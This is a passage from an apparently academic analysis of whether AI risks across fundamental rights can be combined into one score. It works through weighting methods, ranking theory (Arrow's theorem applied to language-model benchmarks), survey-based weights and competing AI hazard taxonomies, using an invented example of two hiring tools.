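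Orwat and colleagues' strongest claim is about human dignity. German lawyers use an "object formula", which forbids treating people as mere objects that serve other people's goals. Orwat and colleagues argue that dignity requires judging people by their individual qualities and not by numbers, and that nobody should balance dignity against other rights. The requirement about numbers doesn't quite rule out measurement, because an assessor who grades how badly a system humiliates applicants is grading the system and not the applicants.

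The ban on balancing is harder to answer. It seems to rank dignity above all other values, but that doesn't make dignity incomparable with them. The philosopher James Griffin called this relation "trumping", where any amount of one value is worth more than any amount of another. A scheme could respect this priority with a veto, rejecting every system that violates dignity and ranking the rest. Deciding what triggers the veto is difficult. Almost any hiring tool has some chance of degrading someone, so a veto on any chance at all would reject almost all of them. Orwat and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet worked out which features of an AI system would count as violations of dignity.

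They do accept that many other rights can be balanced, if the law allows the restriction, the restriction is necessary for a legitimate aim, and the harm isn't out of proportion to that aim. Legislatures and the highest courts normally make these decisions, so for those rights, they object mainly to letting a company's assessor do the balancing.

The law professor Margot Kaminski worries in *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023) that because risk analysis is done across populations, "even immense individual harms may get dismissed" when the collective benefits are large. Suppose a hiring tool saves 100,000 applicants an hour each, valued at €15, and wrongly shuts 40 people out of a profession at a cost of €30,000 each. The benefit is €1.5 million and the harm is €1.2 million, so the tool has a net benefit, even though most of the benefit goes to people who bear none of the harm.

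This example already has a common unit, so a better unit wouldn't answer Kaminski's objection. A scheme would need a separate rule about distribution, such as a limit on the harm any one person may suffer. She adds that analysts often judge whether a risk is acceptable by its effect on an average person, historically an adult white man, which can hide harms to everyone else. Units matter more to her other objection, that assessments tend to neglect harms people can't count in favor of those they can. For instance, an assessor can observe identity theft but not a loss of autonomy.

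### What courts can supply

Gil Gasiola and colleagues reply that courts already do much of what the critics call impossible. In *Bindl v Commission*, an EU court awarded a person €400 in damages for the unlawful transfer of their personal data outside the EU. Courts have also proposed assigning monetary values to violations of the rights to life and personal integrity. EU case law requires judges to assess how serious an interference with a right is before deciding whether it is proportionate.

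The €400 award shows that a court can attach a sum to a data protection violation, but not that the sum measures how bad such violations are in general. The court was compensating one person after the event, and the payment didn't make the transfer lawful. An assessor would have to predict harms to thousands of people who may never go to court. Damages also give the injured person a remedy, which Kaminski finds missing from most AI risk regulation. If an assessor multiplied €400 by the number of expected victims and compared the total with a company's savings, the calculation would use the court's figure without compensating any of the victims.

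Gil Gasiola and colleagues rely more on rankings than on prices. When a court decides that data protection outweighs a company's freedom to do business in a particular case, it ranks the two. If judges prefer A to B in one case and B to C in another, researchers can start to work out how much each consideration counts. Legislators have made similar choices, as in the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, which reflects a political decision about which uses are serious enough to regulate. Severity can therefore be ordinal, meaning that one interference can be ranked as more serious than another without putting a price on either.

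This is a good answer to the claim that rights can't be ranked at all. But a judge usually asks whether some purpose justifies an interference with a right, while an assessor who aggregates risks asks whether a privacy harm and a fairness harm together are worse than two other harms. Court rulings sometimes help indirectly. If the same business interest justifies a certain intrusion into privacy but not a certain act of discrimination, the discrimination is presumably more serious. Even then, the case law only ranks the harms and doesn't show how much worse one is than another, so an assessor still couldn't safely average the ranks.

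### Three readings of "combination"

Gil Gasiola and colleagues note that the Commission has set no specific method for calculating risk under the AI Act. They argue that "probability", "severity" and "combination", the three main words in the Act's definition of risk, are all ambiguous. "Probability", for example, could mean the chance of harming a given person or the chance of harming anyone. If a hiring tool has a 1 in 10,000 chance of seriously wronging any given applicant and screens 50,000 applicants a year, the chance that it seriously wrongs at least one of them is over 99%, assuming the errors are independent.

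They distinguish three main readings of "combination":

- **Expected risk.** The assessor calculates the expected harm, so a catastrophic but very unlikely harm can count as minimal.
- **Balancing.** The assessor also considers the benefits of the system's purpose, how much regulation would reduce the risk, and what the regulation would cost companies and authorities.
- **Severity first.** The assessor starts with severity, and looks at probability only for systems above a severity threshold. This saves effort, since probabilities are often hard to estimate.

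An assessor could also start with probability, and the order can change the result. Suppose a regulator scores severity from 0 to 100 and calls a system high-risk if its expected harm is over 10. Before applying this test, it screens out systems with a severity below 50, or else systems with a probability below 50%. The three systems here are invented:

| System | Severity | Probability | Expected harm | No screening | Severity first | Probability first |
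|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits checker | 80 | 20% | 16 | High-risk | High-risk | Not high-risk |
| Advert selector | 20 | 80% | 16 | High-risk | Not high-risk | High-risk |
| Emergency triage | 100 | 2% | 2 | Not high-risk | Not high-risk | Not high-risk |

The first two systems have the same expected harm, but starting with severity catches only the benefits checker and starting with probability catches only the advert selector. (If the regulator just used the two cut-offs and dropped the expected-harm test, the order would affect only the cost of the work.)

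The triage system isn't classed as high-risk in any column, although it could do the most harm. Screening by severity can't fix this if the final classification still depends on expected harm, because a screen can only remove systems from the high-risk group. To include the triage system, the rule would have to class a system as high-risk on severity alone and treat low probability at most as a reason to remove it later.

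Gil Gasiola and colleagues favour combining a severity-first approach with balancing, because they read the AI Act as working in roughly this way. With some exceptions, the Act bans police from using real-time facial recognition and similar remote identification in public spaces, however unlikely harm may be in a given case. It lists high-risk uses by how severe their effects could be, then lets a provider argue that its own system poses no significant risk. Purpose also matters, since the Act bans emotion recognition at work but allows it for medical or safety reasons, even though the intrusion on workers may be the same.

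The two parts of this combination need different kinds of scale. Sorting systems into broad classes by severity first takes only a ranking and a cut-off, so ordinal grades are enough and no common unit is needed. The balancing analysis does need one, because it includes expected risk and the amount by which regulation reduces it. An assessor can't meaningfully multiply a probability by a grade of "high", or subtract compliance costs in euros from the result.

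The researchers also warn of "risk hacking", in which companies choose whichever interpretation gives the lowest risk. For example, a company could collect little data, observe no harm and report a probability of zero. The researchers recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations, which would make such choices visible, though a regulator would still have to decide which estimate to use.

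### Balancing by formula, or keeping rights apart

Novelli, Casolari and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Assessment*, try to do the balancing with numbers. They reject ordinary cost-benefit analysis because market prices don't suit constitutional rights. Instead they adapt a formula from the legal theorist Robert Alexy:

*W* = (*I* × *W*ₓ) / (*C* × *W*ᵧ)

*I* is how much the restrictions in one of the Act's risk categories interfere with the value the AI system serves, such as public safety. *C* is how important it is, in the circumstances, to protect a competing value, such as privacy. *W*ₓ and *W*ᵧ are the general weights of the two values. The assessor chooses *C* after studying a realistic scenario, including the sources of danger, the people exposed, their vulnerabilities and the safeguards in place.

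*I* is 16 for a ban, 4 for high-risk rules, 2 for limited-risk rules and 1 for minimal-risk rules. The four grades of *C* have the same values. Novelli and colleagues suggest that a category is proportionate if the resulting ratio is between 1 and 4. In their first example, a ban gives (16 × 4) / (8 × 2) = 4, which is at the top of that range. In their second, high-risk rules give (4 × 4) / (8 × 16) = 1/8, which is below the range, so the category should change.

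Both examples set *C* at 8, which isn't one of the four grades. If the assessor rounded it down to 4, the first result would be 8 and the ban would be disproportionate, but rounding it up to 16 would give 2 and make the ban proportionate. In the second example, no category would fall in the acceptable range, because even moving the system up to a ban would raise the result only to 1/2.

Novelli and colleagues say that nobody can assign compulsory values to rights in advance, and that attempts to set a strict hierarchy of EU rights have failed. They don't claim that their own numbers are the true values. They also acknowledge that their model assumes commensurability, so the model can't be evidence for it. The model's main use is to make an assessor's judgements explicit enough for someone else to challenge. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) applies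 a similar approach to software that predicts reoffending. The assessor first estimates the size of the risk from its likelihood and severity, then applies a balancing test.

Mantelero agrees that balancing should come after the assessment of harm, but he wants a separate result for each right, with no total across them. A credit-scoring system that discriminates doesn't become acceptable because it protects personal data well. The assessor gets a likelihood by combining the probability of harm with the share of the relevant group exposed to it, and a severity by combining the gravity of the harm with the effort needed to reverse it. A four-by-four table then converts the two into a risk level. All the grades are in words, and experts adjust the tables to the context and record their reasons.

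This avoids adding privacy harms to fairness harms, but someone still has to judge, within each right, whether a grave harm that is easy to reverse is worse than a moderate one that isn't. Mantelero argues against compensation on legal grounds. He accepts that social scientists could build a composite index of harms to rights, but objects that it would conflict with how the law treats rights. That is a reason not to use a common scale, but it doesn't show that one is impossible.

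He suggests plotting the separate results on a radial graph, with one spoke per right, to compare different designs of a system. If the hiring tools' four dimensions were the spokes, the two tools' lines would cross. Tool A's good privacy couldn't make up for its unfairness, so its developer would have to fix the unfairness or show that a stronger interest justified it. If both tools passed on every right, the employer would still have to choose between them, and the graph wouldn't show how much weight to give a remaining difference in fairness against one in transparency.

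## How would the weights be set, and by whom?

An employer with two legally acceptable tools still has to decide how much a difference in fairness counts against a difference in transparency. In a weighted sum, whoever picks the weights makes that decision. If fairness has weight *w* and the other three dimensions share the rest equally, the two hiring tools score:

Tool A: 5*w* + 2(1 − *w*) = 2 + 3*w*

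Tool B: 3*w* + (10/3)(1 − *w*) = 10/3 − *w*/3

The two are equal when *w* is 0.4, which is the 40% tie mentioned earlier.

The tipping point changes if the remaining weight isn't split equally among the other dimensions. A ranks ahead when *w*, the weight on fairness, is less than (1 + *t*)/3, where *t* is the weight on transparency, B's worst dimension. The tipping point therefore rises from one third when transparency has no weight to one half when it has all the weight not given to fairness. An employer who gives fairness less than a third of the weight should prefer A, and one who gives it more than half should prefer B, however they weight the other dimensions.

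### A weight is an exchange rate

*Multiattribute value elicitation* (Morton, 2017) compares scores on different scales to amounts in different currencies, with weights as the exchange rates. A weight therefore has no meaning until someone defines what the two ends of each scale stand for, and a 40% weight on fairness should not be read as "fairness is 40% of what matters".

Suppose the assessor bases the fairness grade on the gap between older and younger applicants' chances of selection, which is 8 percentage points for Tool A and 4 for Tool B. If a grade of 1 means no gap and a grade of 5 means a gap of 8 points, A gets a 5 and B gets a 3, as before. Then a worse tool comes on the market, with a gap of 16 points, and the assessor stretches the scale so that this tool gets the 5. A's grade falls to 3 and B's to 2.

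| | Scale ends at 8 points | Scale ends at 16 points |
|---|---|---|
| Tool A, with fairness at 50% | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Tool B, with fairness at 50% | 3.17 | 2.67 |
| Less risky | B | A |
| Fairness weight at which they tie | 40% | 57% |

An employer who kept fairness at 50% would switch from B to A, though neither tool has changed. Each step on the new scale covers twice the gap, so the weight on fairness should double relative to every other dimension. Parnell and Trainor (2009), writing about engineering trade-offs, say that many analysts miss this and set weights by importance alone.

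Morton goes further and calls questions like "how important is this criterion relative to that one?" meaningless. People can say how much they would pay for a safety feature that saves a given number of lives, but nobody can say whether saving money is in general more important than saving lives.

### Swing weighting

Swing weighting replaces questions about importance with questions about specific improvements. In Morton's example, a house buyer imagines a house that is bad in every way. It costs £220,000, is far from the centre, has no character and measures 500 square feet. The buyer can raise one feature at a time to the best level available, and says in what order they would make these improvements (or "swings"), then how much each is worth as a fraction of the first.

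This buyer would first cut the price to £120,000, so that swing gets a weight of 1. Moving to the centre gets 0.85, an extra 200 square feet gets 0.5, and character gets 0.3. The analyst can then check these weights by asking the buyer about other choices. On this buyer's value scale, cutting the price to £180,000 is worth half as much as the full cut. The weight for size is therefore right only if the buyer would be equally happy with a 500-square-foot house at £180,000 and a 700-square-foot house at £220,000.

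For the hiring tools, an employer could imagine a tool that scores 5 on everything and ask which score to bring down to 1 first. Here are two invented employers, with the first swing set at 100:

| | Fairness | Reliability | Privacy | Transparency | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First employer | 100 | 60 | 50 | 30 | 3.25 | 3.13 |
| Second employer | 100 | 80 | 70 | 50 | 3.00 | 3.17 |

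Both rank the four dimensions in the same order, yet the first should buy B and the second should buy A. So an industry would need to agree on more than the order of its priorities.

Morton notes that when people choose from a list of options, analysts often use the worst and best options as the ends of each scale. That works for someone choosing a house, but it wouldn't work for AI assurance, because an assessor often examines one system at a time, and a buyer may later compare the report with one on a system the assessor never saw. A common scheme would need fixed ends for each scale before anyone could discuss weights.

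### When a weighted sum is valid

Even careful weights can't rescue a weighted sum if the dimensions interact. The condition for using one is preferential independence, which Keeney and Raiffa listed in 1976 among the requirements for a set of criteria. Roughly, the rate at which someone would trade one dimension for another must not depend on how the system scores on the rest. (With only two dimensions, the mathematics needs a slightly stronger condition.)

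Morton gives the example of a house buyer who wants a park or a swimming pool nearby, but cares little about the pool if there is a park. Adding points for each would overrate a house near both. Health economists avoid a similar mistake by multiplying length of life by quality of life. If they added the two, an extension of zero years would still earn points for excellent health.

AI risks can interact in the same way. If a model holds no personal data, an intruder can't steal any from it, so stronger defences do less good than they would for a model trained on medical records. But a weighted sum gives the same credit for the same security improvement in both cases. Morton replaces the park and the pool with the aim behind them, a place to exercise. An assessor could likewise replace part of privacy and part of security with one dimension for harm from leaked data, but other harms from an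 intrusion, such as manipulated rankings, would then have to be counted separately.

### Experts and the public

Morton distinguishes experts, who know the options, from stakeholders, who can affect a decision or are affected by it. For publicly funded science projects, he suggests that scientists do the scoring and stakeholders' representatives set the weights. By the same logic, a tester should measure Tool A's fairness gap and somebody else should decide how much it matters.

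Experts don't agree on which AI risks matter most. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts about 24 AI risks in three rounds, showing them each other's answers between rounds. The experts estimated how likely each level of harm was, which is not the same as giving a weight, but they also named the three risks that worried them most over the next five years. Only 26.8% named the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks. Random choice would have given each risk 12.5%.

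To compare such different harms, Saeri and colleagues needed a common severity scale, which implies exchange rates between them. Its top grade starts at more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, which works out at $100,000 per death at the threshold. A pilot version set the financial threshold at $10 billion, or $10,000 per death. The researchers raised it because some of the risks already cost more than $10 billion a year, a reason unrelated to how bad a death is. They acknowledge that the anchors for different harms may not match in severity. For instance, a permanent authoritarian regime might belong with 100 million deaths rather than one million. They think getting experts to agree on the scale would take a separate study.

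Another option is to ask the people whom AI systems affect. Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026), in *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, gave 777 people in the United States a series of choices between flawed systems, in one of four settings. In one question about hiring, the options ran from a system that strongly favoured brunettes but was otherwise correct to one that favoured nobody but was highly incorrect. These were the majority choices in two of the settings:

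| Choice | Hiring | Mortgages |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness or accuracy | Accuracy (68%) | Accuracy (75%) |
| Fairness or privacy | Fairness (76%) | Privacy (60%) |
| Fairness or security | Fairness (51%) | Security (67%) |
| Security or privacy | Security (57%) | Privacy (67%) |

Privacy here means that an employee can't work out whether a particular person's sensitive data was used to train the system. Security means that nobody can manipulate the results. People favoured fairness in two of its three comparisons for hiring but favoured the alternative in all three for mortgages, so weights from one setting would misrepresent their views in the other. Large minorities also disagreed on most questions.

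These percentages aren't weights either. The options used words like "slightly" and "strongly", so it's unclear how much bias people would accept in exchange for how much privacy. The wording may also have made bias seem milder. Bosri and colleagues described bias as favouring one group, partly to stop people from giving the answer they thought sounded best. Some participants said that favouring a group was less bad than marginalising one.

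The participants also didn't keep the objectives separate. Many regarded inaccurate results as unfair, and feared that leaks and manipulation would lead to discrimination. If people with this broad idea of fairness set its weight, but an assessor applies that weight to a narrow fairness metric and weights accuracy and privacy separately, the scheme counts some concerns twice.

*The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (Carroll, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) estimated numerical weights from the choices of 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia. Each person saw 11 pairs of imaginary AI systems and chose one system from each pair. Each system had four out of eleven ethical principles, and the researchers calculated how much each principle added to a system's appeal. Privacy had the largest weight (0.23), followed by fairness (0.18) and transparency (0.16). The weights for sustainability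 and solidarity were close to zero.

The averages hide large differences. In China, fairness counted for almost twice as much as privacy, while in Australia privacy counted for more than twice as much as fairness. People who imagined applying for a loan cared most about fairness. Carroll and colleagues also sorted participants by their answers into four groups:

- 47% cared a little about responsibility and hardly at all about the other principles
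- 32% gave moderate weight to nearly all of them
- 13% put privacy far ahead
- 8% put avoiding harm far ahead

A scheme built on the average would overstate how much the largest group cares about privacy and understate how much the 13% do.

*AI-Ethics by Design* (2021), an earlier study of 1,099 people in Germany, found more even weights, with fairness, privacy, security and accuracy almost equal and explainability slightly lower. If the employer used its figures for the hiring tools, with accuracy standing in for reliability and explainability for transparency, fairness would get about 26% of the weight. That is below one third, so Tool A would win. But both studies measured the value of satisfying a principle, not of moving from a 5 to a 1 on an assessor's scale. To use the weights, the employer would have to assume that satisfying a principle represents the same change as moving from a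 5 to a 1.

### Legislators and providers

A legislature could choose the weights. It has an authority that experts and survey participants lack, and it can end a dispute without persuading everyone. It would also have to set the endpoints of the scales, and update both as systems change. If legislators followed public opinion in their own countries, the differences that Carroll and colleagues found suggest that Australia and China would choose different weights, so scores from the two countries would not be comparable.

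Providers know their systems best but have a stake in the result. If a tool beats a rival on even one dimension, some set of weights will put it ahead. Tool A's provider could give fairness 35% and Tool B's could give it 45%, and neither figure would look unreasonable. At a minimum, someone else should set the weights, or the provider should have to publish them before seeing the scores.

An assessor can also avoid choosing exact weights by varying them to see whether the result changes, as Morton recommends. For the hiring tools, the assessor could report that A is less risky if fairness gets less than a third of the weight, that B is less risky if fairness gets more than half, and that the answer depends on transparency in between. An employer with firm views about the weights could act on this report, but a regulator that needs a single pass mark could use it only if the system passed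 under every plausible set of weights.

### Whether benefits should count

Schmitz and colleagues suggest including a system's potential benefits in the assessment, perhaps as another dimension, because medical benefits might justify trade-offs that purely commercial ones would not. Benefits matter to the final decision, but that doesn't mean they belong in the risk score.

Suppose fairness has half the weight, so B ranks as less risky, with a score of 3.17 to A's 3.5. The employer then adds a benefits dimension, scored from 1 (large benefits) to 5 (none), and gives it 20% of the total. Tool A saves recruiters a lot of time and gets a 1, while B gets a 3. The totals become 3.0 for A and 3.13 for B. A now ranks as less risky because it saves the employer time, even though it treats applicants just as unfairly as before.

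The new total may be a reasonable guide to which tool the employer would rather buy, but it no longer measures risk. A reader couldn't use it to tell a safe, modestly useful system from a dangerous, very useful one. Reporting risk and benefit separately would avoid this and still let a decision-maker ask, as Kaplan and Garrick want, whether the benefits are worth the risk. The public may not give benefits much weight. Among Carroll and colleagues' participants, beneficence (doing good for people and society) counted for about a third as much as privacy.

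### Ranking without weights

If nobody can agree on exchange rates, an assessor could ignore the sizes of the scores and use only the order in which each criterion ranks the systems. The economist Kenneth Arrow published a theorem in 1950 that limits what this can achieve. It concerns voters who rank candidates, but it holds just as well for criteria that rank AI systems. With at least three systems and at least two criteria, no rule can meet all of these conditions:

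- It works for every possible combination of rankings, and always produces a complete and consistent overall ranking. (If X ranks above Y and Y above Z, then X ranks above Z.)
- If every criterion ranks X above Y, so does the overall ranking.
- The overall order of X and Y depends only on how each criterion ranks those two, and not on any other system.
- No single criterion always determines the result.

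Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, looked for these problems in HELM MMLU, a benchmark that tests language models on 57 subjects and records several metrics for each. They first tried majority voting, where one model beats another if more metrics favour it. On the formal logic questions, the results formed a cycle. GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and brevity, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and brevity.

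The researchers found at least one such cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects. This makes cycles sound more common than they are, because they searched many sets of three metrics and counted a subject if any set produced a cycle. In a broader check, majority voting gave a consistent ranking for 93.65% of 198,702 combinations of models, metrics and subjects.

Averaging each model's ranks always gives a consistent order, but it breaks the condition about other systems, because adding a model can reverse the order of two others. Gordienko and colleagues ranked the 15 most accurate models in each subject by their average rank for accuracy, speed and brevity, and then added one more model. In 44 of the 57 subjects, this reversed the order of at least two of the original 15. In world history, the added model was Llama-2, which was less accurate than all of them. It was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower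 than GPT-3.5, so adding it worsened Claude's speed rank but not GPT-3.5's, and Claude fell from third place to fifth, behind GPT-3.5. The assessor who stretched the fairness scale to fit a new tool caused a similar reversal.

The cycles disappear if the rankings have enough in common. Gordienko and colleagues give three conditions, each of which guarantees that majority voting works (the first two require an odd number of metrics):

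- The models can be lined up, for example from small to large, so that each metric has one favourite point on the line and ranks models lower the further they are from it in either direction.
- Any group of models splits into two parts, and every metric ranks one part entirely above or entirely below the other.
- No two metrics disagree about more than one pair of models.

When all three metrics measured accuracy in slightly different ways, majority voting gave a consistent ranking every time. With one accuracy metric and two efficiency metrics, it did so 81% of the time. These metrics measure performance, not risk, so the results don't show how often voting on fairness, privacy and security scores would give a consistent ranking. If risk dimensions conflict as much as accuracy and efficiency do, 81% is probably the better guide.

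Arrow's theorem also assumes that only rankings are available. It doesn't rule out a weighted sum on fixed, comparable scales, which can meet the other conditions because it uses the size of each difference. For the hiring tools, a majority vote across the dimensions puts A ahead three to one. That vote doesn't count how much better each tool is, although B is two grades better on fairness and A is only one grade better on reliability and on privacy. An assessor could give fairness extra votes, but B would need more than 50% of them to win, compared with 40% of the weight in the sum. The theorem is therefore a reason to find out how large the differences are, but it doesn't prove that AI risks can't be aggregated.

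If an assessor has only rankings, they can settle for a less complete answer. Gordienko and colleagues suggest looking for one system that beats every other, and failing that, for the smallest group whose members all beat everything outside it. Someone can then choose from that group based on what the application needs. In *Partial Rankings of Optimizers*, Rodemann and Blocher (2024) compare algorithms for training models without ranking them all. They call one algorithm better than another only if it is better on some criterion and worse on none. Otherwise they leave the pair unranked, as they would the two hiring tools.

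### Weights for each use

People seem to want different weights in different settings, which supports Schmitz and colleagues' suggestion of separate weights for each domain. Under their proposal, all systems would share lists of technical risk sources and indicators, such as metrics and tests, broken down by the type of model or its function. For each use, a team of ethical, legal and subject experts would then decide how much protection is needed on each dimension, and could express this as fixed weights. The team might start with the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. Assessors could depart from the weights if they justified it.

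This division makes sense because a weight for hiring would mean nothing unless the ends of the scales were fixed, and shared indicators could fix them. Two assessors who examined Tool A would then use the same scale and weights. If the experts gave fairness a weight of 45% for hiring, both assessors would rank Tool A behind Tool B.

It is hard to decide how narrowly to define a use. Choosing surgeons and choosing warehouse staff are both hiring, but an unreliable ranking of surgeons could lead to deaths. Narrower categories would fit better, but they would need more sets of weights and leave fewer systems to compare under each. Allowing departures from the weights also reopens the argument over what they should be. Tool A's provider might say that its tool only decides who gets an interview first, argue for a weight of 35%, and so rank ahead.

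Schmitz and colleagues acknowledge that general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, don't fit the proposal easily, because nobody knows in advance what people will use them for. One could apply it by averaging the weights over a model's actual uses. Suppose the hiring tools' scores belonged to two general-purpose models, and that fairness had 50% of the weight for screening applicants and 10% for programming. Model B would be less risky for screening, and Model A for programming. If screening made up 30% of use, the average fairness weight would be 22%, and Model A would be rated less risky overall. That rating would mainly reflect what programmers need, even though applicants suffer most of the unfairness. It would reverse if screening grew to more than 75% of use, even if neither model changed.

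Giving each dimension the highest weight it has in any use would protect applicants better. But for a model with thousands of uses, almost every dimension is critical to at least one use, so the weights would be nearly equal and do little to show which dimensions matter most.

It seems more promising not to give the model a total score. Its provider would publish a result for each shared indicator, and whoever assessed a product built on the model would apply the weights for that product's use. The assessor would have to repeat some of the tests, since a product's instructions and filters can change how the model behaves. If a recruiter pastes CVs into a general chatbot, there is no hiring product to assess, so nobody would apply the hiring weights.

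## Is there an agreed list of AI hazards to add up?

Shared weights only help if assessors apply them to the same list. The example of the two hiring tools has used four risk dimensions so far, but another assessor could reasonably choose a different set. With four equally weighted dimensions, privacy counts for a quarter of the total. Suppose the assessor splits privacy into two entries, one for leaks of applicants' records and one for sensitive facts the software could infer about them, and keeps all the weights equal. Privacy now counts for two fifths of the total, although neither tool has changed.

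Changes like this can alter a ranking. In this table, each new entry keeps the score of the dimension it came from:

| Equally weighted list | Tool A | Tool B | Less risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original four dimensions | 2.75 | 3.25 | A |
| Privacy split in two | 2.6 | 3.2 | A |
| Fairness split in two | 3.2 | 3.2 | Tie |
| Fairness split in three | 3.5 | 3.17 | B |
| Transparency left out | 3 | 3 | Tie |
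| Fairness left out | 2 | 3.33 | A |

An assessor can cancel the effect of splitting fairness into several entries by giving fairness a fixed share of the weight and dividing that share among them. But people then have to agree on the headings and which entries belong under each. Adding up expected damage instead of averaging scores also avoids the problem. A 1% yearly chance of a leak adds the same amount to the total whether the assessor lists it as one entry or as a 0.6% chance of a break-in and a 0.4% chance of an accident, as long as the damage is the same and no leak counts as both.

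Even a sum of expected damage is wrong if the list of hazards has overlaps or gaps. If a break-in could expose applicants' records, an assessor might enter €10,000 of expected damage under security and the same €10,000 again under privacy. Counts of real incidents in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* also overlap across types of harm, because one incident can involve several types.

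A gap in the list has the opposite effect, because an unlisted hazard adds nothing to the total. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, draw on a workshop of 22 experts and warn that many current methods may only give a lower bound on risk. They see no objective test for when a set of scenarios is complete enough. A lower bound can still help a developer compare safety measures, but it is less suitable for assurance, where people need to know how bad things could get. Lower bounds also can't reliably rank systems. A system with a lower bound of €10,000 a year could be more dangerous than one with a lower bound of €20,000 if its assessor missed more hazards.

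### What the main lists contain

The largest collection is the MIT AI Risk Repository. To build it, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026, *The AI risk repository*) searched for published lists of AI risks and extracted 1,725 entries from 74 documents. They sorted most of the entries into seven domains, such as misinformation, and 24 subdomains. The entries cover fewer than 1,725 distinct risks, because different documents often describe the same one. The researchers also recorded both categories and subcategories, so "privacy risks" and a narrower risk about leaks of sensitive information can count as separate entries.

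Slattery and colleagues suggest that organisations use the 24 subdomains as a checklist. That would be better than picking one of the source documents, which each cover between one and 20 subdomains, with an average of eight. But the repository doesn't record how likely or severe the risks are, or how they interact, so an assessor would still have to do all the scoring.

Other organisations have published much shorter lists. NIST's 2024 profile for generative AI lists 12 risks, including confabulation (confident false statements) and environmental impacts. The EU's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lists four systemic risks: loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. MLCommons, an industry consortium, tests chatbots against 12 hazard categories in its AILuminate benchmark.

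These lists put the same hazard in different places. Take a model that helps a criminal write malware:

| List | Entries | Made for | What an entry is | Where help with malware goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT repository | 1,725, in 24 subdomains | Comparing published lists | A category or subcategory from a source document | Cyberattacks and weapons, and also dangerous capabilities |
| NIST profile | 12 | Managing generative AI in an organisation | A risk that generative AI creates or worsens | Information security |
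| EU Code of Practice | 4, plus any others the provider identifies | Overseeing the most capable models | A large-scale danger | Cyber offence |
| MLCommons | 12 | Testing chatbots | A kind of harmful answer | Non-violent crimes |

If every entry had equal weight, cyber offence would make up a quarter of the EU Code's list of four systemic risks. The two MIT subdomains that mention it would make up a twelfth of the MIT list, and they also cover other dangers. NIST's heading also includes attacks on the AI system itself, which the MIT repository puts in a separate subdomain. None of these organisations proposes equal weights, but an assessor who starts from one of their lists has to undo its groupings before adding anything up.

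The age gap, the hiring tools' main problem, fits under discrimination in the MIT repository and under harmful bias in NIST's profile, but it doesn't fit any of the four systemic risks in the EU Code. It doesn't fit the MLCommons categories either, since ranking older applicants lower is not a harmful answer to a user's question. An assessor who used only the EU Code or only the MLCommons categories could give Tool A a good result.

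The European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, take a different approach in their draft standard prEN 18228, *AI Risk Management* (2026). The main text sets out a process for identifying hazards and leaves each provider to apply it to its own system. Annex A gives examples of hazards and of the scenarios, hazardous situations and harms that could follow from them, but the annex is informative, which means that providers don't have to follow it.

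### Why the lists differ

The lists are hard to merge because they have different purposes and also because they classify risks differently. *The AI Risk Repository* by Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), an earlier and longer account of the MIT project, explains that some documents sort risks by cause and others by hazard or harm. A cause such as "Diffusion of responsibility" doesn't correspond to any one narrower entry such as "Noisy Training Data". The researchers gave up on a single classification and built two. One sorts risks by cause (whether a human or an AI system is responsible, whether the outcome was intended, and whether the risk arises before or after release), and the other by domain.

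Even the domain classification mixes harms (such as unfair discrimination), technical failures (such as a lack of robustness) and background causes (such as competition between developers). Suppose a developer rushes its hiring software to market to beat a rival, the software makes more mistakes about older applicants, and those applicants get fewer interviews. This chain of events could fall under competitive dynamics, unequal performance across groups and unfair discrimination. An assessor who scored all three entries and added the scores would count one problem three times.

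Sorting hazards by cause wouldn't produce an agreed list, because people disagree about causes. Slattery and colleagues found that the stated cause was a decision or action by an AI system in 58% of the entries on leaks and inferences of sensitive information, and one by humans in 27%. The rest were ambiguous or gave another cause. Names can also mislead, since "privacy" means protection from leaks of training data in one document and freedom from government surveillance in another. Two assessors could both report a privacy score without having examined any of the same hazards.

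Some lists also start from a different idea of risk. The AI Standards Hub, a British project, contrasts the chance that a product fails to work as intended with the chance that it harms people. Khlaaf argues that safety engineers have to consider the harm a system could do even when it works as specified. If an employer asks for software that prefers applicants who resemble its current staff, a list of malfunctions could miss the resulting discrimination.

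New capabilities make it harder to finalize any list of hazards. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) reports that the repository had about 770 categories when it opened in August 2024 and over 1,700 by December 2025. The latest additions include lists covering robots and AI systems that carry out scientific research. Much of the growth comes from adding more documents, so the number of dangers hasn't necessarily doubled. But some dangers have only recently begun to attract attention, such as those from several AI systems interacting, which only 7% of the documents cover. If a scheme adds an entry for one of these dangers, an unchanged system could get a higher total than it did the year before.

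### Agreeing on a method instead

Assessors could agree on how to look for hazards and let the list differ from system to system. Khlaaf favours this because long catalogues of possible harms don't explain how each harm applies to a given system, how probable it is or how to look for it. She borrows the term "operational design domain" from self-driving cars, where it means the conditions in which a system is supposed to work. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe on city streets or in snow. She thinks assessing a general-purpose model for every conceivable task is impractical, and that assessors should instead examine each intended use separately.

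For each use, the assessor works through five categories and the ways they could interact:

- the application, such as healthcare or recruitment
- the people involved, including users, data labellers and the people the system judges
- the vector, meaning the part of the system through which harm could arise, such as its training data or its interface
- protected characteristics, such as age or disability
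- assets, such as data, money and staff

The assessor then records each hazard in a table row, with its source, trigger and possible effects. One of Khlaaf's examples is a skin cancer classifier whose training data doesn't represent some groups properly. The trigger is using it on a patient with non-white skin, and the effect is a higher risk of missing a cancer. In another, a data labeller suffers mental distress from having to read material that promotes hate crimes against people of the labeller's gender identity. A list of harms to users would omit this, because the labeller never uses the finished product.

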